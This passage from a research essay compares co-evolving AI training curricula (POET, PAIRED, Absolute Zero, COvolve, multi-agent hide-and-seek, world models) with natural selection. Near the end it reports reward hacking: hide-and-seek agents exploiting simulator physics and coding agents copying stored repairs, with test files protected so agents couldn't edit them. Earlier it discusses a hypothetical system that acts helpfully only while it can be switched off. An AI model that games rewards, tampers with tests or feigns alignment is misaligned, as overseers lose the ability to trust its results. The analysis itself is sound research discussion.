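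Mowshowitz thinks the quality of the best available judge matters most, since the judge doesn't have to be the model in training. He also worries that the model will learn to exploit the judge's flaws, and that this will get worse each round. Both points apply directly to the verifier in a co-evolving curriculum, because the process can go further if the verifier is better and can reward the wrong thing throughout training if it is flawed.

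Since that exchange, language models have begun to improve by practising on tasks that other programs write, as the Tencent team's terminal agents did. This makes Byrnes's scenario more plausible than it was in 2023. But the Tencent agents learned from tasks that a program could check, as Pope would expect, and one short training run is little evidence of whether models can improve without limit. Byrnes's objection also doesn't depend on the comparison with natural selection. He argues in his later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, that the evolution of humans is not a great analogy for the development of general AI.

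Another commenter on Pope's post accepted his explanation of human history but suspected that culture would still give AI systems a boost. The commenter suggested that human knowledge becomes much more useful once a reader understands it well enough to choose what to study and to build one insight on another. An AI system that crossed this threshold might suddenly get far more out of text it had already read. The commenter cited the scientific revolution as a second acceleration, long after culture began. This is only an intuition, but the test of relevance doesn't rule it out, because a model that keeps all its parameters could still cross such a threshold.

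### Whether genetic fitness is a target

Critics also dispute the argument that human goals show how far a learner can stray from what it was selected for. That argument usually assumes that evolution optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes passed on through their own children and their relatives' children. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

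Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that evolution had no single fixed goal. On his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in particular conditions, and selection can favour opposite traits at different times. For example, some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Selection sometimes favours these bacteria and sometimes favours those that save energy by making neither. If selection also pushed our ancestors in many directions, then our drives are the result of those changing pressures, and they aren't evidence of how far a learner will stray from a single fixed goal.

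*Concepts of fitness and selection* supports the first step of this argument. It examines four definitions of fitness and concludes that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But this doesn't settle whether selection has a consistent direction, because a measure can track something that always matters.

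In the main critical comment on Sotala's post, the commenter agrees that calling fitness the objective is sloppy and that fitness isn't a single stationary thing. But the commenter says the same is true of reinforcement learning, especially when many agents train together. Early in training, the Go program AlphaGo might be rewarded for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but the reward disappears once its opponents learn to defend against it. The commenter also thinks something constant lies behind the changes. Selection may favour light moths in one place and dark moths in another, but in both it favours the colour that helps moths survive and reproduce.

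Sotala replies that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning. Only its tactics change, and every reward pushes it towards positions in which it has won. He thinks the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again. Humans also evolved the desire for surviving offspring alongside many others, such as the desire to make art, that are much less directly connected to reproduction. Evolution didn't just improve how we pursue a single desire.

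The commenter isn't persuaded, because winning positions in Go also vary with the opponent's tactics, just as the ways to survive vary with the hazards. The commenter predicts that AlphaGo is a set of separate drives for different situations and has no abstract desire to win that it reasons about. Sotala expects this too, but says training would still have shaped all those drives in the same direction.

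Which of them is right depends on how the co-evolving curriculum is designed. Self-play at a fixed game fits Sotala's description of AlphaGo. A curriculum that changes both the tasks and the reward, as RLAnything does, could be more like the bacteria in his example, because behaviour that scored well one month could score badly the next. Even then, some motives might grow steadily, like the interest in levers and helpers in Ngo's tower example. So a changing reward may leave a learner without one stable final goal but still teach it to value the same means.

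Sotala and the commenter agree on more than their dispute about fitness suggests. Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, so training an AI system to pursue a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal in another. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect the system's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. The commenter thinks the weaker claim is enough to justify the whole worry. Abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't specify particular actions, so they can lead to entirely new ones when circumstances change. For most of history, nobody could have eradicated a disease, but people with the same drives eventually learned how diseases work and eradicated smallpox.

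Sotala thinks this example is reassuring. Ancient people wouldn't have understood the medicine, but they would have understood why anyone wanted to get rid of a disease, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If AI systems extended their drives to new situations in the same way, he argues, we would generally be happy with the result. This assumes that the drives were good to start with. The commenter is worried about a system that behaved helpfully only because people could switch it off, and whose underlying drive leads to something very different once they can't.

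Sotala also suggests that developers have an advantage over evolution because they can train a system towards one explicit goal from the beginning. A third participant disagrees. A process that selects for one thing also selects for anything that produces the same results under the same conditions, and it often favours a simple substitute because that takes fewer resources to learn or run. A dragonfly's brain is too small to contain the concept of genetic fitness, and growing a bigger one would have made the dragonfly less fit. If that is right, having an explicit goal doesn't help a developer unless it changes what the training rewards. A self-generated curriculum could rule out some substitutes by producing more varied tasks, but only if the substitute and the intended goal lead to different behaviour on some of those tasks and the verifier can tell which behaviour is the intended one.

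## What decides which tasks and learners are kept

Whether or not genetic fitness counts as a goal, biologists can write the rule of natural selection as a short equation. Take a population with several heritable variants. Call variant i's share of the population xᵢ and its fitness fᵢ, meaning the rate at which its members leave descendants, and call the average fitness of the whole population f̄. The replicator equation is then:

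rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

A variant's share grows if its fitness fᵢ is above the average f̄ and shrinks if it is below. After one generation, the new share is the old share × fᵢ ÷ f̄. Suppose a tenth of wolves have long legs and raise 2.2 cubs each, while the others raise 2. The average is 2.02, so long-legged wolves will make up about 10.9% of the next generation.

The equation omits mutation and luck, but it can describe co-evolution, because fitness may depend on what other organisms do. Deer that outrun today's wolves may not outrun those wolves' descendants. Each species has its own equation, and the fitness values in one change as the other species evolves. Neither equation has a term for how instructive a variant is to other organisms. Fast deer spread because wolves fail to catch them. Over many generations they may also make the wolves faster, but they don't leave more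 fawns as a result.

The designer of a co-evolving curriculum has to supply at least one selection criterion, and usually supplies one for learners and another for tasks. Training changes the learner based on how well it does its tasks, while tasks are kept or dropped based on how much the learner could gain from them. Natural selection, by contrast, applies the same criterion, reproductive success, to both deer and wolves.

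### Minimum standards

Minimal criterion coevolution is probably the designed rule closest to biology. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The program doesn't rank the candidates that pass. Similarly, an animal in the wild only has to do enough to reproduce, and nobody grades how well it does so. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) presents this kind of minimum standard as an alternative to the usual picture of evolution as a competition for the highest fitness.

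The resemblance is only partial. Wild animals that reproduce still differ in how many descendants they leave, and the replicator equation describes those differences. Also, a maze reproduces only if something solves it. This makes it more like a flower, which sets seed only if an insect can reach its nectar, than like a deer, which must avoid being caught before it can reproduce.

A single run produced a broad range of mazes, which became more complex over time. But Wang and colleagues, whose program POET builds on this method, point out that once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better. They also note that the method discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if a little training would be enough, so complexity can increase only by drift.

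POET trains its walkers on their courses, so it can accept courses that they can't yet finish. In the 2019 experiments, it used these rules to copy courses, filter the copies and move walkers:

1. A course can be copied once its walker scores at least 200.
2. Each round produces 512 copies with small random changes, for example stumps that are 0.2 units higher or gaps that are 0.4 units wider.
3. A copy passes if the parent course's walker gets 50 ≤ score ≤ 300 on it.
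4. The most novel of these copies have priority, and the oldest courses retire if there are too many.
5. A walker from another course takes over if it beats the current walker, either immediately or after one step of training there.

The score rises with the distance covered, so a walker can reach 50 without finishing the course. POET can therefore keep a course that no walker has completed.

Judging novelty requires a measure of how different two courses are. POET originally compared features such as stump height, which would mean inventing a new measure for every new kind of task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, instead compare how courses rank the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but may come first on a course with high stumps. If a new course puts the walkers in an unusual order, it probably poses a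 new kind of problem. The program ignores differences between very low scores and between very high ones, converts the scores to ranks, and calculates:

novelty of a course = average distance between its ranking and the five most similar rankings

The enhanced version also makes it harder for a walker to take over another course. A visiting walker must beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after the extra training step. Under the old rule, a walker could take over a course through one lucky run.

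### Regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object that people have to set POET's score thresholds by hand, and that the program uses a lot of computation on courses it then discards. They wanted a rule that adjusts the difficulty automatically. In their method, a designer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and a generator fills them in. A generator that places walls at random seldom produces much structure. One that earns reward whenever the learner fails is rewarded for walling off the goal.

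Their answer is to reward the generator for regret. Calculating it requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows in advance, so they train another learner, called the antagonist, on the same mazes. Their program, PAIRED, then estimates:

regret ≈ antagonist's best return − learner's average return

Training adjusts the learner to raise its own return, and adjusts the generator and the antagonist to raise the estimated regret. In a maze with no route to the goal, the learner and the antagonist both get zero return, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward. It gets a reward only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't yet solve reliably. As the learner masters simple mazes, the generator has to build more complex ones.

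If this process settles at an equilibrium, the learner's largest regret on any possible maze is as small as it can be, which is called minimax regret. If success and failure are clearly distinct and some single way of behaving succeeds on every solvable maze, then a learner with minimax regret also succeeds on every solvable maze. But training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Later methods mostly do without the antagonist. Prioritized Level Replay makes random levels, scores them and stores the high-scoring ones for training. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels. Jiang shows simple levels turning into complex ones through a series of such edits, each of which had high regret for the learner at the time. Both methods estimate regret from the learner's own record. One common estimate, MaxMC, works out the following at each step of an attempt and takes the average:

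highest return so far on this level − return the learner now predicts

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how well such estimates of regret work. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the robot never solved to levels it always solved. MaxMC didn't pick out the levels the robot solved some of the time, and tended slightly to favour the ones it solved most often. Another common estimate, based on how far results exceed the learner's predictions, did only a little better. So the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which senses only the distance to nearby obstacles, can't predict its returns well. True regret worked well as a selection rule where they could calculate it.

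### Success rates

Rutherford and colleagues replace regret with a simpler score. If the learner succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the task's learnability is p(1−p). It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds. They give three reasons for the formula:

- The chance of a successful attempt to learn from is p, and the room for improvement is 1−p. Their product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
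- In two simple models of learning, earlier researchers proved that choosing the task with the highest p(1−p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.
- The variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1−p), so the score measures how inconsistent the learner is.

By default, the program Sampling For Learnability lets the learner try 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the learner on batches of 256 levels, half from the store and half new, and rebuilds the store after every 50 updates.

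Rutherford and colleagues compared methods by testing each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and looking at the ones where it did worst. Their method beat the regret-based methods and training on purely random levels in four environments. But it needs tasks with a clear success or failure and a simulator fast enough that thousands of extra attempts take little time.

Success rates are also easy to calculate for language models. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it writes a short program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the model must then predict the output without running it. For each puzzle, the model in its role as proposer receives:

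reward = 0 if none or all of the attempts succeed, and otherwise 1 − the fraction that succeed

This favours hard puzzles only up to a point, because the model makes a limited number of attempts and will usually fail all of them on a very hard puzzle. If the true success rate is p and the model makes n attempts, the average reward is (1−p) − (1−p)ⁿ. With two attempts, this equals p(1−p), which is highest at a success rate of 50%. With eight, the most rewarding success rate is about 26%, and with 64 it is about 6%. The number of attempts therefore determines how hard the puzzles will be, as well as affecting the budget.

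Zhao and colleagues report that two seven-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests after training only on their own programming puzzles. The models clearly learned from the combination of proposer, interpreter and solver, but this result doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

### Four tasks

The rules give different results even in simple cases. Suppose a learner gets a return of 1 for solving a task and 0 otherwise. Task A is impossible. Task B is solvable, but the learner has never solved it. The learner solves task C half the time and task D 95% of the time.

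| Task | Success rate p | 1−p | Regret | p(1−p) | Absolute Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D: solved 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

A generator rewarded for the learner's failures scores tasks by 1−p, which gives A and B the same score. Regret ranks B first and A last. Learnability and the Absolute Zero reward rank C first and give both A and B zero.

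The learner fails every attempt at both A and B, so its own results can't distinguish them. True regret can, but only because it includes the best achievable return, which a training program usually has to estimate. PAIRED scores B at 1 if the antagonist has solved it and 0 otherwise. MaxMC scores B near 0, because the highest return so far is 0 and the learner should by now expect a return of about 0.

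A program can sometimes detect the difference in other ways. In Absolute Zero's output-prediction puzzles, the interpreter has already computed the right answer, so every valid puzzle has a solution. The proposer still earns nothing for B, which is reasonable because a learner that always fails can't learn from it. The Tencent team's hardest terminal tasks have the same fault, even though they too have answers. Regret therefore overrates B as practice for this learner at present. POET can keep B if the walker gets far enough along the course, or if a walker from another course can already handle it.

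Now suppose that A, B, C and D are four types of prey in equal numbers, and p is the chance that a predator catches one before it breeds. If all survivors have the same number of offspring, a type's fitness is proportional to 1−p. By the replicator equation, the next generation will be about 39% A, 39% B, 20% C and 2% D, and in the generation after that, A and B will each make up 44%. If the predators then evolve a way of catching B, A will come to outnumber B too. Selection favours A because no predator can catch it, although it gives predators the least useful practice of the four.

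Biology seems to have no general mechanism that keeps challenges at the limit of what a lineage can handle. There are local exceptions. Adult meerkats, for example, give young pups dead or disabled scorpions before live ones. Selection can favour this behaviour because it helps the adults' relatives survive, even though the scorpions gain nothing from being suitable practice.

Most of the challenges our ancestors faced under natural selection were therefore poor training material, either too easy to matter or fatal whatever they did. A generator that finds tasks like C should need fewer attempts to produce a given skill, so evolution's slow pace is a weaker guide to how long this kind of training will take. Choosing such tasks also weakens the prediction about self-preserving motives, at least where the generator is the only source of pressure. A proposer in Absolute Zero gets no reward for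 a puzzle that the solver always fails, so its reward doesn't push it to keep getting better at beating the solver.

A designed generator relies almost entirely on a score that estimates how much the learner could learn from each task. If the score is wrong, the learner may get nothing useful to do. In biological evolution, droughts, parasites and rivals keep testing a species without any such estimate.

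### When a high score teaches nothing

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when a program calculates regret perfectly. In its T-shaped mazes, the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the learner can't see which. The learner earns 1 for finding the goal and loses 1 for choosing the wrong arm. It can only guess, so it earns 0 on average. The best possible behaviour in either maze is to turn towards the goal and earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and practice can't reduce it for both mazes at once.

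Ordinary mazes in this example have a maximum return of 0.9, so their regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret will therefore produce T-mazes indefinitely, and the learner will rarely or never practise on the ordinary mazes it could learn to solve. The learner's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so this outcome is optimal under minimax regret.

Beukman and colleagues' repair, ReMiDi, works in rounds:

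1. Train on the levels with the highest regret for a fixed period.
2. Keep the learner's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Exclude levels that the learner can't tell apart from them, and begin again with the highest-regret levels that remain.

In theory, each round of ReMiDi can reduce the largest regret on the remaining levels without increasing regret on the earlier ones. The test was a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the learner could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess for ten times the reward or penalty. The standard method trained its learner almost entirely on the guessing levels, and that learner then failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's learner always pulled the right lever when it could see the answer. On the guessing levels, both learners succeeded about one time in 64, the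 rate expected from chance.

The same pattern appeared with simulated robots, where some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. A four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi scored 257 on ordinary walking, compared with −50 for one trained with the standard method.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem, and they say it hasn't caused much trouble in most earlier tests. One reason is that in many of those tests, a single learner could do well on every level. Another is that programs use rough estimates of regret, which happen to make the problem less serious. The researchers expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex.

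Replacing regret with p(1−p) wouldn't necessarily help. A learner that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25. Beukman and colleagues mention older methods that score a task by how much the learner improves after practising it. A coin toss would score zero on that measure. But the program has to observe the learner for longer, and small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck.

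Since then, much of the work on generators has moved from mazes to language models, and researchers have tried several other scores. (They have also studied regret as a remedy for proxy goals.) In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed Absolute Zero's reward to peak at a 50% success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. An earlier system, R-Zero, had used the same reward successfully, so Chae and colleagues conclude that its gains came from other parts of its design. This was a small test of one system, but it suggests that aiming for exactly 50% matters less than the theory implies. With the original reward, the proposer's questions still became harder during training.

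Chae and colleagues also found a possible limit on what such rewards can achieve. The trained models did better than the original ones when they had only a few attempts at each test problem, but with many attempts, the original models did at least as well. We would expect this if training on partly solved tasks mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. Getting much further would require tasks like B, or easier tasks that lead up to them.

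Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, reward a proposer for the content of its problems. Their model writes and solves planning problems, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make. The reward is:

validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if an outside program can solve the problem and 0 if it can't. Correctness depends on whether the proposer's own code gets the same answer. Structure measures, among other things, how many of the variables matter and how tightly the constraints connect them. After each round, the solver attempts the new problems, and those of medium difficulty set the target for structure in the next round. Jiang and colleagues report better results with this approach than with a reward based on success rate. The learner's frontier still guides the generator, but a person also had to decide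 what makes a planning problem worth solving.

A success rate doesn't measure whether a task is interesting. A learner might solve each of a million mazes half the time, even if each maze was made by moving one wall in the previous one. *OMNI* (2023) argues that tasks should be interesting as well as learnable, and that a language model can judge this because it has learned human ideas of what is interesting from its training text. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write a new task after seeing a few related ones from an archive. The program then finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and the model judges whether the new task is different, surprising or worthwhile enough to keep.

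The procedure resembles a researcher checking the literature before publishing an idea. It has no counterpart in the replicator equation, where two variants with the same fitness spread equally fast even if one is dull and the other remarkable. If a curriculum like this keeps producing interesting tasks, human culture will be partly responsible, so the result will be weaker evidence that an evolution-like process can keep producing them by itself.

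### Whether an arms race could do the same job

Biological evolution may not need a score, because rivals keep each other at about the right level. A snake faces newts whose parents were nearly as poisonous, so the challenge grows in small steps. Strong defences also tend to burden prey, which may stop them from becoming uncatchable.

Self-play is the best evidence for this view. A program that plays a fair game without draws against an exact copy of itself wins half the time. Its success rate p therefore stays at 0.5, where p(1−p) is highest, without anyone scoring the opponents for learnability. This helps explain why AlphaZero could keep learning for so long. But AlphaZero's designers arranged for it to play an equal opponent, whereas nothing ensures that snakes and newts are evenly matched.

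The argument from the energy used in defence is weaker than it looks. In the four-task example, suppose that being uncatchable takes so much energy that prey of type A have 60% fewer offspring. Their fitness falls from 1 to 0.4, below C's 0.5, so selection favours C over A. If the reduction is only 40%, A's fitness is 0.6 and selection still favours A. The outcome depends on how much the defence reduces fitness, and there is no reason why that should match what predators are able to learn.

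Observations of real arms races are mixed. The newts and garter snakes are roughly matched, though perhaps mainly because the snakes adapt. The early laboratory races between bacteria and phages soon ended because the bacteria became something like task A. The sample of races in the wild is also biased toward long ones, since a race that ended quickly leaves much less evidence.

PAIRED provides a more direct test, because its learner and antagonist compete on the same tasks. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, ran it on a car-racing game where the generator draws the tracks. Early on, the generator found tracks that suited the antagonist, and the learner never caught up. After about two million steps, the tracks became much simpler, because the generator could earn regret from easy tracks that only the antagonist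 could drive. After five million steps, the learner still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist could, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

PAIRED had stopped producing useful challenges, even though every track was drivable and the estimated regret stayed high. Mediratta and colleagues improved it by having the learner imitate the antagonist and by changing the generator's training so that it didn't settle on a narrow range of designs. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the best competing methods in several environments.

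An arms race can keep tasks near the limit of a learner's ability as long as both sides improve at similar rates and neither can reach an unbeatable position. Matched self-play often meets these conditions. A separate task generator usually doesn't, because it can block a maze with one wall or write an unsolvable problem in one sentence, while the learner improves only gradually. The long arms races in nature are therefore better evidence about learners that train against opponents of similar skill than about generators that write tasks for learners.

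## Who sets the rules of the training world

A generator can block a maze with one wall because somebody has already decided that mazes have walls, that the learner can't climb them, and that reaching the goal counts as success. These decisions concern different parts of a training world:

- Its laws determine what happens after each action.
- Its space of possible challenges contains every task that the generator could produce.
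- Its test of success determines which outcomes earn reward.

In formal definitions, researchers separate how a training environment changes from what it rewards. Li and colleagues define an environment by components that include its possible states, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the learner's action. The reward function gives a number for each state and action. A designer can change either function without changing the other, and so can reward a learner in the same maze for finding the exit or for visiting every room.

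In nature, the challenge, the outcome and the measure of success come together. When a seed lands on dry ground, the chemistry of water and cells makes the dryness a challenge and also determines whether the seed germinates. The plant succeeds to the extent that it leaves descendants, and no separate evaluator has to confirm this. An animal that starves can't gain descendants by looking well fed. Organisms do deceive one another, but the resulting survival is real, as when a harmless hoverfly puts off a hungry bird by looking like a wasp.

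A learner in training can sometimes score well without doing the task, if the program that scores it checks the wrong thing. An animal can't survive just by looking well fed. The history of life is therefore evidence about what happens when this kind of false success is impossible, and designers of training have to rule it out themselves.

### The space of possible challenges

The original POET defined each obstacle course by a short list of numbers, such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET could change the numbers but couldn't invent a new kind of obstacle.

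Such a list limits how much novelty a program can produce, however long it runs. If a course has three features with ten settings each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible courses. A finer scale adds more courses but few new skills, because a stump 2.41 units high requires the same jump as one 2.40 units high. The learner will have nothing new to learn long before the program has produced every course.

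Wang and colleagues measured this effect. They counted a course as progress only if it was neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the walkers the run had produced so far, and if some walker eventually solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations.

Their enhanced version draws the ground with a small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the ground's height. The first networks are simple and draw only flat or sloping ground. Random changes then add nodes and connections, and the landscapes become more intricate. In theory, such networks can draw any landscape. The number of new, solved courses was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though it rose a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn.

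Wang and colleagues still expect the count to stop rising eventually. The network can generate any cliff, but the walker always has the same two legs and may run out of new landscapes it can physically cross. It also has the same task in every landscape, to travel quickly to the right. The laws of the world or the test of success can therefore still limit a richer space of challenges.

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, went further and had the language model GPT-5.2 write code for both the environments and the policies, the programs that choose an agent's actions. They used grid mazes with keys and locked doors, a flat arena full of obstacles, and a driving simulator. Each round goes as follows:

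1. The model writes several variants of an earlier policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The system tests every policy in every environment and records the success rates.
3. From these it calculates a mixture of policies, which picks one policy at random for each attempt. It chooses the proportions that make the lowest success rate in any environment as high as possible.
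4. The model writes several variants of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

The mixture stops the system from forgetting how to handle old environments. Suppose policy 1 always succeeds in environment X but succeeds only 20% of the time in Y, while policy 2 succeeds 40% of the time in X and 80% in Y. Used alone, policy 1 has a worst-case success rate of 20%, and policy 2 has one of 40%. If the system uses policy 1 a third of the time and policy 2 otherwise, it succeeds 60% of the time in both environments.

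The fourth step favours environments where the agent fails, so it could select impossible ones. To keep the mazes solvable, Sygkounas and colleagues gave the model functions for checking them, which it may not alter. One searches each maze for a route to the goal, and the model must discard any layout without one. In the arena, another check looks for a path wide enough for the agent, and a function outside the model's code decides whether the agent has reached the goal. The driving instructions forbid buses and trucks and require that at least one way of driving works. The arena instructions encourage the model to invent new difficulties "as long as the task remains the same".

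COvolve's environments became harder over time. In a town not used in training, the mixture of driving policies succeeded 71% of the time and the latest policy alone 62%, though these averages come from only two runs of the whole process. On three standard mazes, both succeeded every time. COvolve is good evidence that a language model can write ever harder versions of tasks that people have chosen. Because the goal never changes, it doesn't show whether a model can keep inventing new kinds of task.

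Letting the generator also choose the goal would be much harder. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, point out that a fully general generator would have to produce an entire decision process, including its reward function. They avoid the problem by working in Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. The generator only has to write a statement, and Lean checks whether the learner has proved it.

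Even a reliable checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Generators rewarded only for the right level of difficulty tend to drift towards artificially complicated problems. In one such run, over 80% of the generated theorems ended up with conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". Bailey and colleagues prevented this by adding a language-model judge that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved theorem from a fixed set of 3,323. They wrote the judge's criteria after reading the problems generated in a long trial run and noting their faults.

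After 200 rounds with the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the fixed theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had made 6.3 million attempts by then, so the result is stronger evidence that long practice on particular problems helps than that the smaller model is better in general. The generator wrote the practice problems, but people supplied the target theorems and described what makes a good problem.

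### The laws of the world

Most of these generators leave the laws of the world to an existing simulator or programming language. An early experiment showed how much can depend on the details of such laws. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and two ramps. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but the two teams went through six stages:

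1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. After 10 million more, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
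6. Hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could hold on to it and push itself forward, taking the box with it, which a person standing on a crate can't do. So the last two of the six stages depended on a quirk of the simulator, and the arms race might have ended sooner with more realistic physics.

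According to Packt Hub, hiders also learned to use flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would occasionally take a box and keep running. Baker and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways the builders didn't intend.

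Animals also take advantage of physics. A soaring bird, for example, gains height from rising air without flapping its wings. Riding a box was as legitimate in the simulator as walking, and it counts as an exploit only because the designers wanted the simulator to resemble real physics. If the agents later have to work in the real world, skills that depend on the simulator's mistakes will be useless to them. Designers may also correct the mistakes during a project, and learners then lose abilities that had been useful. Species also lose abilities when their surroundings change, but the laws of motion stay the same.

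Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in their game as "inherently bounded" and think it is unlikely to expand beyond the six stages without changes to the environment. The agents' skills were also hard to reuse. On five tests with the same objects and controls, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three tests, but not on the other two. This is weak support for the prediction that such training produces general capability, though a world with only boxes, ramps and walls allows only a very limited test of it.

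Some researchers now hope to replace hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that learn from data to predict what happens next. Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known example. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) describes how Genie 2 could turn a single image into a world for a person or an AI agent to move through. DeepMind said the model could give future agents "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". But these worlds stayed consistent for at most a minute, and most published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

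Two years of progress have brought that promise closer but have not delivered it. Genie 3 can keep a world coherent for about a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*. Public sessions are limited to 60 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*. DeepMind released a research preview of Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it has better physics and stays consistent for up to two minutes. Users can change the weather or add people and objects by typing while the simulation runs, and DeepMind names training environments for robots and agents as one possible use. An agent could practise picking up a cup in two minutes, but most of the work people want agents to do takes far longer.

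With a world model, designers no longer write the laws at all. They choose the training data, and the network's predictions become the laws, including any mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the resulting problem precisely. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that:

expected return of A > expected return of B, according to the model

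expected return of A < expected return of B, in the real environment

For example, a world model trained on few examples of breaking glasses might predict that a robot will clear a table fastest by throwing the glasses into the sink. Training inside the model would then reinforce throwing. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a limited planning horizon within which a learner can avoid a weaker form of the problem. World models are therefore risky as the sole source of a long curriculum, because longer and more varied training gives learners more chances to find the models' mistakes.

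Li and colleagues contrast the reliability of environments written as code with the almost unlimited variety that neural networks can generate, and see room for a better balance between the two. Even with a perfect world model, designers would still have to decide what the agent should achieve and how to detect that it has done so, because a stream of realistic images doesn't include a score.

### The test of success

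The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learner can earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. The reward may be flawed, so designers need to change what they reward. Or the reward may be reasonable but the environment may contain a loophole that they need to close. The survey describes the boundary between these cases as fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

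Coding agents have recently exploited loopholes in their training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that had to repair or complete software. Some searched the project's stored history, found the correct repair and applied it. Others copied a finished version of the missing code from another folder. The developers then deleted the revealing history and the spare copies, and protected the test files so that an agent couldn't raise its score by editing them.

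Copying wouldn't be cheating in nature. A hermit crab that moves into an empty snail shell gets real protection from a shell it didn't make. An agent that copies a correct repair also produces working software, so the test result is accurate. The developers object because they wanted the agent to learn how to write repairs, which the test doesn't measure. Natural selection isn't meant to teach anything, so a successful organism can't have skipped something it was supposed to learn.

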